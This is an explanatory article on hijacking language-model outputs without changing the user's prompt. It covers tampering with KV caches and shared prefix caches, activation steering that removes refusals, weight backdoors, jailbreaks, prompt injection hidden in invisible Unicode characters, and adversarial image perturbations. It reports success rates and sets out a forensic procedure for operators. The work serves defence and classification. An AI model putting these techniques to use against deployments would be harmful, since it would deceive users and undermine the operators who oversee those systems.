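# Output hijacking of language models with unchanged prompts

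## How a prompt becomes hidden states and cached memory

In output hijacking with an unchanged prompt, an attacker controls a large language model's answer without changing the user's request. The attacker alters the model's intermediate results, its stored memory of earlier text, or the code and files that produce them. Prompt injection, which is better known, needs hostile text in the question or in a document that the software fetches to answer it, but this attack can work when the input contains none. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, redirected answers by overwriting part of a model's cached memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, redirected answers without modifying the memory directly, by submitting their own requests to a simulated service whose users share a cache.

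The steps between the prompt and the answer determine whether a deployment is vulnerable to such attacks. One short prompt is enough to show most of these steps.

### From text to the next word

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this prompt through the model.

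A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers. In an example from its documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the question "What's in this image?", together with an image placeholder and the markers of the chat format, becomes ten numbers that begin 1, 3, 7493, 1681. The exact cut differs between models, but suppose that the Dallas prompt also becomes ten tokens, one for each word and one for the colon.

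The model then looks up each number in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer design that language models now generally follow, and used vectors of 512 numbers. It added a second vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, since nothing else in the design registers word order. Many newer models instead rotate some of the later vectors by an angle that depends on position.

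From here on each token has a hidden state, the vector that the model holds for it at each layer. A layer does two things to that vector. Its attention part brings in information from other token positions, and its feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in:

h′ = h + attention(h), then h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

(The formula leaves out the rescaling before each step.) Because each layer adds to the hidden state, anything else a program adds to it also passes to later layers. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to shift the output, relies on this.

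After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token, "is", by a large matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The serving software picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the likelier ones, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" in its hidden states. They found groups of features, which are patterns of internal activity that match a recognisable concept, linked in a chain: "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" promotes "Austin". A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" exists alongside the chain. To test the chain, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model then answered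 "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas, so changing the hidden states can steer an answer in a chosen direction without changing the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had full access to the model's internals, and they warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The result therefore does not show that models represent every fact this neatly.

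### Attention and the three vectors behind it

The attention step deserves a closer look, because its ingredients are what a server stores. From each token's hidden state the model computes three further vectors by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Vaswani and colleagues combine them like this:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one row per token, and dₖ is the length of a key. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likens the operation to a memory in which the query is a request, the keys are addresses, and the values are the contents. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps these scores from growing with the length of the keys. Without it, large scores would push nearly all the weight onto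 a single token. Softmax turns each token's scaled scores into weights that sum to one, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring other tokens, that the query at "is" has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the keys of "Dallas", "capital" and "of". Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the value vector of "Dallas" gets two thirds of the weight in the attention output at "is". If an attacker alters the key of "of" so that its score rises from 0 to 4, the weights become 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84, and most of the weight moves to the value vector of "of". The attacker could instead alter the value vector of "Dallas", which would change the output without changing the weights.

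In each layer, a real model runs many such calculations in parallel, called "heads", each with its own matrices. The 2017 design had eight per layer. The language models discussed here also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get zero weight. A token can therefore draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### The KV cache

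After producing "Austin", the model runs again to produce the next token. Attention combines the new query with the keys and values of the ten prompt tokens, which have not changed because of the mask. If the model recomputed them at every step, most of its work would be redundant, so serving software stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a KV cache for the model to read.

*InferScale* (2026) describes two phases of work on a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, fills the cache with keys and values for every token at every layer, and produces the first output token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, reading the cache and adding one new entry per layer at each step. Prefill determines how long a user waits for the first word. This wait can be long for long prompts because the attention computation grows with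 the square of the prompt's length.

Decoding reads the cache repeatedly. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, count TS + T(T − 1)/2 reads of cached positions. A 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer therefore requires 219,900 reads. Each of the 200 steps reads every prompt position, so if someone alters an entry after prefill, the change can affect all the text generated afterward.

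The cache is also big. Its size in bytes is 2 × L × H × D × S × b, where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads that store keys and values, D the length of each vector, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 such heads, vectors of length 128 and two bytes per number, the cache takes 320 KiB per token. The Dallas prompt, which is 51 characters long, would take a little over 3 MiB. A prompt of 128K tokens takes about 40 GiB, half the memory of an 80 GiB graphics processor, and a hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens take nearly 1 TiB.

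Those sizes have changed where the cache is stored. Software used to keep it in one processor's memory and free that memory when the request ended. Li and colleagues describe systems that now move the cache between processors, into a server's main memory, onto solid-state disks or across a network, and keep it for later requests. Each adds a place where the stored numbers exist outside the computation that produced them.

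### Why a stored token carries its past

In the first layer, a token's cached key and value come from its own embedding and position. In the second layer, they come from a hidden state into which the first layer's attention has already mixed the earlier tokens, and every further layer mixes again. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states the general rule that, under causal attention, a token's hidden state depends on all tokens up to and including it, and on no others. The cache therefore stores different vectors for "Dallas" after "the state containing" than after "a television series called".

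In principle, those vectors preserve all of the preceding text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain conditions, two different prompts never produce the same hidden states, and they give a method for recovering the exact prompt from them. To measure the size of the effect in practice, Zhang and colleagues placed various texts before the same passage and compared its cached vectors with those of the passage alone. The keys differed by roughly 50% and the values by roughly 25%.

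A cache entry is thus labeled with a readable token, but its contents reflect a whole history that a person cannot identify from that token.

### Prefix caching and shared servers

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's long instructions or a document several people are asking about. Prefix caching reuses a stored KV cache when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. vLLM divides the cache into blocks, 16 tokens each by default, and identifies each block by a hash (a short fingerprint) of its own tokens and all the tokens before them. Only full blocks are reused, so if two prompts share their first ten tokens and each block holds four, the second request reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the rest. Operators want this for the savings, which *Tutti* (2026) puts at up to about 90% of the cost per token when a prompt hits the cache.

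Prefix caching should not change the output, and according to vLLM's documentation it doesn't. Because of the causal mask, if two prompts have identical tokens up to some point, their keys and values up to that point are identical too, no matter who computed them. Zhang and colleagues accept this argument and regard prefix reuse as secure against an attacker who cannot write to the cache directly. The argument assumes that the lookup returns the right entry and that the entry is intact. It does not apply to position-independent reuse, which reuses a passage's cache regardless of the text that came before it.

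Most large services are multi-tenant, meaning that many customers' requests run on the same machines at once. These requests draw memory blocks from a common pool, and where prefix caching is on, one customer's request may reuse blocks computed for another customer's request. A vLLM request can include an optional "cache salt", an extra value that goes into the hash, so that only requests with the same salt share blocks. Zhang and colleagues write that vLLM shares caches by default, but *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes prefix caching as something the operator switches on, so operators would benefit from checking the setting in the version they run.

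### What the output depends on

An answer depends on the text, the model's weights (the learned numbers in its matrices), the cached state and the serving code that connects them, plus chance where the software draws tokens at random. Of these, the user of a hosted service sees only the text.

Each of the hidden ingredients can change an answer by itself. Ganesh and colleagues showed this for cached state. They let a model begin an answer about making espresso, then replaced part of its cache with cached state from a text on the life cycle of stars. In some runs the model switched to writing about stars, even though the prompt and the weights were unchanged.

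Faults in serving code have changed model outputs without any attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, and a few users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A separate compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Whether it did so depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported a similar fault, in which a caching change dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation history. A deliberate change that affects only a few chosen requests should be even harder to notice than these accidents.

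### Access levels and success rates

Research on these attacks distinguishes white-box attackers, who can see the model's weights and internal values, from black-box attackers, who can see only its inputs and outputs. In the white-box tests of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker prepares the attack on a local copy identical to the target model. In their black-box tests, the attacker prepares it on a different model and hopes it also works on the target.

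Neither term specifies what the attacker can change. The white-box attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work cannot read or alter anything on the victim's server, whereas Ganesh and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and write the cache. For a deployment, whether attackers have white-box access and what they can change are separate questions. The first is often easy to answer, because if the service runs a model that anyone can download, every outsider can have white-box access to an identical copy.

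Studies usually report two success rates. The untargeted rate is the share of trials in which the attack changes the output, and the targeted rate is the share in which the model produces exactly the output the attacker chose. If 90 of 100 outputs change and 60 of those match the attacker's target, the untargeted rate is 90% and the targeted rate is 60%. In 30 trials the attack changed the output but did not produce the target, and in 10 it had no effect. Zhang and colleagues count a targeted success only if the output also differs from what the model would have produced without the attack, so their targeted rate can never exceed their untargeted rate.

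When the software picks tokens at random, some outputs change without any attack. This inflates the untargeted rate unless the tester also measures how often it happens. For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues set the target to the opposite of the correct answer. If the model was originally right and still answers yes or no, any change in its answer hits the target. A high targeted rate on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of control than the same rate on questions with open answers.

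## Deciding whether an attack belongs to this class

Representation-level manipulation means changing a model's hidden states or cached state by a route other than the text of the request being answered. Every prompt changes hidden states, so the definition depends on the route. In the espresso experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, the new content entered through memory while the request stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues describe two other attacks that write to the cache directly, one by flipping bits in the stored value vectors and one by disturbing the stored keys. All of these attacks require system-level access.

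Because the definition specifies "of the request being answered", an attacker can work entirely in text and still meet it if the text belongs to a different request. For example, one user's request may leave state in a shared cache that another user's request picks up. Invisible characters and altered images do not meet the definition, because they change the input even if a person reading the request notices nothing.

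The definition doesn't depend on the attacker's aim. Someone who adds a vector to stop a model from refusing wants the same result as someone who types a jailbreak, but the two attacks leave different traces and need different protections.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and weight backdoors

In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that an application combines with the user's request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) discusses an assistant that summarizes a user's unread emails. If one email contains an instruction and the model carries it out, the sender has injected a prompt. The user's request is unchanged here too, so the test for this class has to cover the whole input, including the emails.

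In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model drops its safety rules. Villa and colleagues give the example of a harmful request written in a language or encoding that the safety training barely covered.

A weight backdoor changes the model's learned numbers, usually through doctored training data, so that the model misbehaves when a certain trigger appears. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might recommend an unsafe library whenever a request mentions a particular company.

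The class needs a rule for backdoors, because altered weights also change hidden states by a route other than text. A sensible rule separates learned behavior from a fixed addition to the hidden states. If the attacker has trained the model to react to a trigger, the attack is a backdoor. If a model file holds a constant vector that the model adds to its hidden states whatever the text, the effect is the same as activation steering by the serving code, and the attack belongs with representation-level manipulation. Some altered files will be hard to classify, but this matters little to an operator, since comparing them with trusted files exposes both kinds.

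| Attack | What carries the attacker's information | Victim | Access the attacker needs | What a log of the prompt shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation-level manipulation | Hidden states, cached vectors, or code and files that add vectors | The user whose request the model is answering, and the operator | Write access to memory, cache, code or files; with some shared caches, an ordinary account | An ordinary request |
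| Prompt injection | Text in an email, web page, document or tool result | The user and the operator | A way to place text where the application will fetch it | The hostile text, if the log includes fetched material |
| Jailbreak | The text of the request | The provider, and anyone the output harms | An ordinary account | The hostile text |
| Weight backdoor | The model's weights | Users and the operator | Training data or model files | An ordinary request, perhaps with the trigger in it |

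The last column assumes a log of everything that reached the model, including the instructions the software added and the documents it fetched. A log of only the user's messages looks just as normal under prompt injection. Even with a full log, an investigator has to run the model again to distinguish representation-level manipulation from a backdoor with an inconspicuous trigger.

### Three checks, in order

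Suppose a deployment answers "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Three checks narrow down the cause. A user of a hosted service can do only part of the first check, so the operator has to do the rest.

The tester first retypes the visible text and compares its token numbers with the ones the server logged. If they match, the request contains no hidden characters, and the tester can move on. If they differ, the original may contain an invisible character, and a correct answer to the retyped version suggests that the input caused the wrong one. But a tampered cache entry could produce the same result. Prefix caching finds blocks by a hash of their tokens, so one changed token can make the server skip the tampered entry and compute fresh state. To separate these explanations, the tester runs the original tokens with an empty cache. If a hidden character caused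 the answer "Sacramento", the model will give that answer again.

The clean re-run uses the same tokens and model files, with an empty cache and no added vectors. Restarting the suspect server is not enough, because its code may add the vectors again. The tester needs a separate process running serving code from a trusted copy, with the same sampling settings and number format. The tester should also save the suspect cache first, since clearing it destroys the evidence.

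If the clean re-run gives "Austin", the text and the model files produce the right answer by themselves, so the cause was in the cached state or the serving code. Representation-level manipulation should give this result, but so would an accidental fault, like the caching change at Anthropic that dropped earlier reasoning. The re-run shows where the error arose, but not whether someone caused it deliberately.

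If the clean re-run still gives "Sacramento", the tester replaces the model files with trusted copies from the publisher whose checksums match the published ones. This time the tester should start from the text rather than the logged tokens, because the files include the tokenizer, and an altered tokenizer could turn "Dallas" into the token for "Oakland". If the answer changes, either someone altered the deployed files or they were a different version. The cause may then be a backdoor or a stored vector, and comparing the two sets of files should show what differs.

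If the model still answers "Sacramento" in this check, either the text itself causes the answer, as in prompt injection or a jailbreak, or the model is wrong about Texas. However, the procedure cannot detect a backdoor that the attacker planted through the publisher's training data, because the reference files contain it too.

A single run of each check is enough only when the software always picks the most probable token. If the software samples at random and the untouched model answers "Sacramento" in 5% of draws, twenty clean re-runs have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of never producing that answer. A tester who saw twenty correct answers might then wrongly blame the cache for one unlucky draw. It takes 59 re-runs to bring the chance of missing the answer below 5%.

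Comparing token probabilities takes fewer runs. The tester gives the same tokens to the suspect deployment and the clean one, then compares the probability of "Sacramento" in each. Values of 0.90 and 0.05 would settle the question after one run of each. For a longer answer, the tester feeds the suspect text to both and compares the probabilities token by token. Small differences are weak evidence, because batching requests together can slightly change the probabilities, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu note in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026).

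### Whether a prompt could produce the same states

All of this treats text and internal state as separate causes. Mishra and colleagues prove that activation steering can put a model into internal states that no prompt would produce exactly. If every state an attacker can write were also one that some prompt would produce, the separation would be only practical, and a red team (testers who attack their own system) could cover both causes by trying enough text.

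They consider steering that adds a vector v, scaled by a number λ, at every token position in a chosen layer:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁; sᵢ) + λv

Here F computes the hidden state at position i from the earlier states and the current token sᵢ, and r̃ᵢ is the steered result. The mapping from prompts to states would be surjective if every possible state had a prompt that produces it in the unmodified model. By the theorem, steered states such as r̃ᵢ almost surely have no such prompt, meaning that exceptions have probability zero.

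A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can produce only a finite list of hidden states from text. If each hidden state were a single number and the list were 0.3, 1.1 and 2.6, adding v to 0.3 would give another number in the list only if v were exactly 0.8 or 2.3. A v drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the list is vastly longer, but it is still finite, so the same reasoning applies.

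Proving this requires the model's components to be real-analytic, which means that they equal their own Taylor series near every point. The initial weights must also come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* uses the same assumptions to prove that different prompts give different hidden states. The squared distance between the states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states is therefore enough to show that practically all weights do. A further argument shows that training does not undo this.

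Mishra and colleagues put the steering vector into the distance. With Θ for the weights, r′ for the hidden state of a candidate prompt and f for the state that the model computes just before the addition, and with λ set to 1, they study

g(Θ, v) = ‖r′ − (f + v)‖²

When v is zero, g is the distance between two unsteered prompts, which is not identically zero by the earlier theorem. So g can be zero only on a set with no volume, and a randomly drawn steering vector has zero probability of producing a match.

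In practice, a steering vector is usually the average hidden state over one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, minus the average over a contrasting set, such as harmless ones. Unlike a random vector, it depends on the model's weights, so the proof has to construct weights for which the steered state and the candidate's state differ. The construction assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the second condition fails for chat models, because their template opens every prompt with the same markers. The proof as written therefore does not cover chat models, though the gap looks repairable and does not affect the result for random vectors.

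An attacker could also choose the vector so that the steered state at one position equals the state another prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues show that the match almost surely breaks at the next position if the attacker keeps applying the same vector.

### What the experiments add

The experiments can support the theorem but not prove it, because nobody can try every prompt. Mishra and colleagues used three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters. They steered each model in two ways, by removing the direction associated with refusal and by adding an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

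The main test used SipIt, the recovery method from the injectivity paper. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. It recovered every prompt from normal hidden states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. This suggests that an investigator who tried to read a "hidden prompt" out of steered states would probably find only what the user had typed.

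SipIt assumes that the unknown prompt is as long as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the question, a known way to weaken refusals. The attack worked on the Llama model with 32 and 64 examples, but the hidden states moved further from the steered ones as examples were added, so text and steering had produced similar behavior through different internal states. In another test, the same model copied a steered answer word for word when instructed to, but its hidden states still did not match the steered ones.

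The copying test also shows the limit of the theorem. The model reduces each final hidden state to one token, and many states lead to the same token, so a state that no prompt can reach may still produce an answer that a prompt can also produce. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write that no prompt exhibits the steered behavior, but their proof covers only the hidden states behind that behavior.

The theorem concerns exact equality, which is a demanding standard. Even a vector far too small to change any answer would move the model into states that no prompt can produce, so the theorem does not measure how much damage an attack can do. It also does not rule out a prompt whose states come very close to the steered ones, a question that Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the proof does not cover quantization, which reduces that precision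 further. However, a Llama model quantized to four bits showed the same pattern in the experiments.

### What follows for text-only red-teaming

For red-teaming, the attack rates are more useful than the theorem. Mishra and colleagues ran 572 harmful requests through several models and counted a reply as compliant if it contained no common refusal phrase. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of the requests without an attack, 92.8% under a simple text-based attack, and 99.0% under steering. They also tested a version of this model hardened by latent adversarial training, which disturbs hidden states during training so that the model learns to resist. The text attack's success rate fell to 0% on that version, but steering still succeeded in 91.0% of cases.

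A red team that had tried only this text attack would have called the hardened model safe. For this one attack, that conclusion might be reasonable if the model runs on a hosted service whose internals are out of reach, but it would be wrong wherever someone can write to the model's state. Success with steering also doesn't show that customers can get the same behavior through prompts. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two success rates separately. Their measure is also loose because it records only whether the model stopped refusing. An attacker who wants one particular false answer needs much finer control.

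### Cached state that comes from real text

The theorem concerns one fixed vector added at every position. An attacker who can write freely to memory can instead copy in the state that the model computed for some other text, as in the espresso experiment. The HijackKV attack relies on the state that an ordinary request leaves in a shared cache. In both cases a prompt produced the state, so the non-surjectivity result does not show that such entries are unreachable from text.

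The mixture produced by position-independent reuse is harder to classify. The model takes the keys and values for a matching passage from the cache and computes the rest from the current prompt. The injectivity theorem suggests that no single prompt would produce this combination. The states before the passage identify the victim's text, and the states inside it identify the text that preceded the passage when the server stored them. If these texts differ, no single prompt can begin with both. This is an inference from the theorem, which covers hidden states. Neither paper proves it for keys and values combined from two requests.

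A red team can reproduce this kind of attack with text alone by sending two requests. It sends the first as the attacker, to fill the shared cache, and the second as the victim. Testing each prompt with an empty cache will never show the effect.

The attacker's source text should also help investigators, because it may survive in the log of another request. Recovering it from the cache is less promising, since SipIt needs the hidden states at every position from the beginning, and a stored passage may lack the positions where the attacker's text stood. The injectivity paper argues that recovery from a final state alone is possible in principle, but gives no efficient method.

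### A jailbreak that hidden states explain

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that, despite its name, does not belong to this class, because it works entirely through the text of the prompt. The attacker writes a request whose context gives a harmless word the meaning of a forbidden one, and the model answers as if the request used the forbidden word.

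The work's new contribution is its explanation. Yona and colleagues decoded the hidden state of the harmless word at each layer, partly by copying it into a separate prompt and having the model describe it. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the word kept its ordinary meaning in the early layers and took on the forbidden meaning in later ones. Earlier research had found that refusal in this model is easiest to control at layer 12, where the word still looked harmless. Yona and colleagues suspect that the model in effect checks the request before the dangerous meaning has formed. They also suggest that the word may carry both meanings at once, with the harmful one too weak to trigger a refusal.

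The evidence fits either account. The layer-by-layer averages come from 29 requests on which the attack had already worked, so they show the model's internal activity during successful attacks but cannot establish what caused the success. The headline success rate of 74% on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is an average of graded scores for how specific and convincing the answers were, not the share of trials that succeeded.

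The three checks clearly show that this attack is a jailbreak. The log contains the unusual context, and both the clean re-run and the run with reference files should reproduce the answer, apart from sampling variation. Every attack through text can be explained in terms of hidden states, because text can only affect the output through them, so such an explanation doesn't help classify an attack.

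### The class in published taxonomies

An organization that finds a case will want to file it under a recognized heading, but none of the ten titles in OWASP's current list of risks for language-model applications refers to tampering with hidden or cached state. OWASP, a community project on software security, published the list in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first. The other nine entries concern excessive agency, the disclosure of sensitive information, misinformation, unbounded consumption, poisoned data and models, the supply chain, badly handled output, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and the exposure of hidden context.

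Altered serving code or model files would fit under supply chain risks, and a weight backdoor under data and model poisoning. A tampered cache entry has no obvious category. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor's guide to the list, the information disclosure category includes cache-hit behavior as a way data can leak, but such a leak lets an attacker learn from a cache without changing its contents.

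MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, sorts them by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate goal, and then by technique. Its "Impact" tactic covers damage to a system's integrity, including data tampering, so an output hijack fits under it. Because a tactic does not specify a method, it remains open whether ATLAS has a technique for writing to a model's state. The same question is open for the taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute. OWASP (2026) says its guide maps risks to both frameworks, but none of the guide's ten headings names this class of attack, so the mapping may not lead to an entry that does. Until someone finds a specific entry, an incident report should describe the attack route in plain words.

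The formal framework of Villa and colleagues has a more definite gap, because it doesn't let the attacker write to hidden states or a cache while the model is answering. It defines security through a game in which an attacker with stated powers tries to make a system give an unacceptable result. The system computes its answer from the prompt, the context (system instructions, fetched documents and tool results) and the trained model. Depending on the version of the game, the attacker may see the model, query it, alter the training data or alter the context.

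The game also lets the attacker choose the prompt, whereas in an unchanged-prompt attack the victim writes it. Villa and colleagues compare six attacks and classify those that happen while the model is answering as transient and only those on training as persistent. But a cache entry tampered with while the model is in service can persist and affect later requests that reuse it.

Villa and colleagues say that their list of attacks is incomplete and that the framework should be able to cover new ones. To cover this attack, the framework would need to include stored state as a fourth input, add the ability to write to that state as an attacker capability, and require the prompt to be fixed before the attacker acts.

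## Checking for input changes that a person cannot see

Text can contain invisible characters, and the pixels of an image can change by amounts too small to notice. A request may therefore look unchanged to the user even though the model receives a different input. Investigators should rule this out early, because users would report the same problem if a cache had been tampered with, and input changes are much easier to check.

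### Characters that take up no space

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters with no shape of their own. Zero-width joiners make software connect neighboring characters. Variation selectors set the form of the preceding character, such as a plain or colored check mark. A variation selector after an ordinary letter changes nothing on the screen, but it stays in the text even when the text is copied and pasted.

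A tokenizer encodes invisible characters as well as visible ones. If its vocabulary has no entry for a rare character, it typically encodes the character's bytes instead, which produces several tokens. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, counted these tokens for all 256 variation selectors. GPT-4's tokenizer turned 92% of the selectors into four tokens each, and Llama 3.1's turned 91% into three.

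Gao and colleagues used the selectors to make four open models follow a prompt injection. Each of their 50 test prompts asked for the sentiment of a sentence, then told the model to ignore that task and judge whether a message was spam. Without selectors, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B never switched to the injected task, and Mistral-7B switched in 12% of trials. The researchers then added a string of selectors and altered it at random, keeping the changes that made an answer beginning with "Spam" more likely. With the finished string, all four models performed the injected task in every trial. Random selectors, without this search, caused the switch in 56% of trials on Vicuna and 38% on Mistral, but never on the Llama models.

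The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because every prompt contained the injected instruction in visible text. The hidden characters only made the model follow that instruction. The search also needed the model's token probabilities and targeted a single opening word. The result does not show that invisible characters can make a model give a chosen false answer to an otherwise honest prompt.

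In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) came closer to testing that by hiding the instruction. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an instruction, encoded in invisible characters, to give a particular wrong answer. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, produced 8,308 outputs across all conditions. When the models had no tools and no hint about the encoding, they gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool that runs Python code but still no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. It reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations only when the prompt also explained the hidden characters, typically because the model wrote a program to decode them.

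An attacker who controls only a web page or an email normally cannot add such an explanation to the system's instructions, so hidden messages look like a small risk for a plain chat service using these models. The risk is larger for agents that run code and load tool descriptions written by outsiders.

### Small changes to an image or a recording

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn an image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the embeddings of the text. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen answer and adjust the pixels accordingly. For an image x, a question q and a target answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the attacker looks for a change δ that minimizes

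−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 16/255 means each value can change by at most 16.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, applied this method to LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. They minimized the sum over many questions so that one image would work even with questions it had not been prepared for. On 1,000 new instructions, the model produced the attacker's exact sentence in 94% of cases at a limit of 4/255 and 99% at 8/255, but never at 2/255. Making the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome was harder. An image prepared for this succeeded on 10% of test questions at 16/255 and on 85% with no limit. Images prepared on one model failed completely on another.

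Separate later attacks have improved control over the output's wording and transfer to other models. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an altered image often stops working when the user asks a different question. On InternVL-2.5, a standard attack produced the exact target sentence in 92.8% of trials with the question used to prepare the image, but in only 3.5% with unrelated questions. In the successful cases, the answer's tokens gave more attention to the image than to the question. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term rewarding this pattern to the formula, and success with unrelated questions rose to 95.7%. On three other open models, it was between 64% and 68%. The attack needs white-box access, and the images transferred poorly to other models.

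In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. For each of 100 image pairs, they altered one image so that the model would describe the other. They first covered parts of the image to see which regions affected the model's description, then computed the pixel changes on freely available encoders. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, the attack succeeded in 97% of cases on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini and 70% on Claude. When they used an open model instead of the target to find the influential regions, these rates fell by only four to six percentage points.

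That study set a low bar for success, however, because the description of the altered image needed a similarity of only 0.3 out of 1 to that of the target image, as scored by an automated judge. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge, but raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the success rates to 45%, 40% and 11%. Limiting pixel changes to 4/255 also lowers the rates, to 26%, 11% and 1%. The attack can change how a model describes an image, but this gives an attacker much less control than dictating a sentence would.

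That difference may explain why one kind of attack transfers and the other does not. To make a model misidentify a picture, an attacker only has to make the encoder's output resemble that of another picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model report a military tank as an ambulance. The attacker needs full access only to the vision encoder and can reuse the image against other systems built on the same encoder. An attack that forces an exact sentence also depends on the language model behind the encoder.

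An audio recording is also a list of numbers, so an attacker can in principle alter it in the same way. Bailey and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on injecting instructions through both images and sounds. But all the success rates above come from images, and they may not hold for audio, which passes through different encoders and compression.

### What the received bytes reveal

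All these changes exist in the bytes that the server receives, so an operator who saves the request can later examine it and rerun it on another machine. If the cached state was altered instead, the saved request shows no change, and the evidence disappears when the server frees the memory.

An operator can find hidden characters by logging token IDs, since a log viewer may hide the characters as the user's screen did. The strings in Gao and colleagues' injection test contained hundreds of selectors, which would add more than a thousand tokens to a short question. Encoded messages can be much shorter. One encoding that Graves tested needs only one invisible character per letter, so an operator who checks only the token count could miss a message.

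Invisible characters are harder to remove because they do not all belong to one Unicode category. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and found 130 that showed nothing in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Other programs may display some of them. A filter that removes only these two categories would miss all 256 variation selectors, which belong to a different category. Unicode's common normalization forms, NFC and NFKC, do not remove variation selectors either.

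A filter that deletes every invisible character would damage legitimate text. Graves points out that Indic scripts and many emoji need zero-width joiners, and recommends targeting the patterns that encode messages, such as suspicious zero-width sequences and the "Tags" characters, a block of invisible counterparts to the ordinary alphabet. An investigator can strip every invisible character from a copy of the request, since a broken emoji does no harm when testing, then run both versions with an empty cache and compare the answers.

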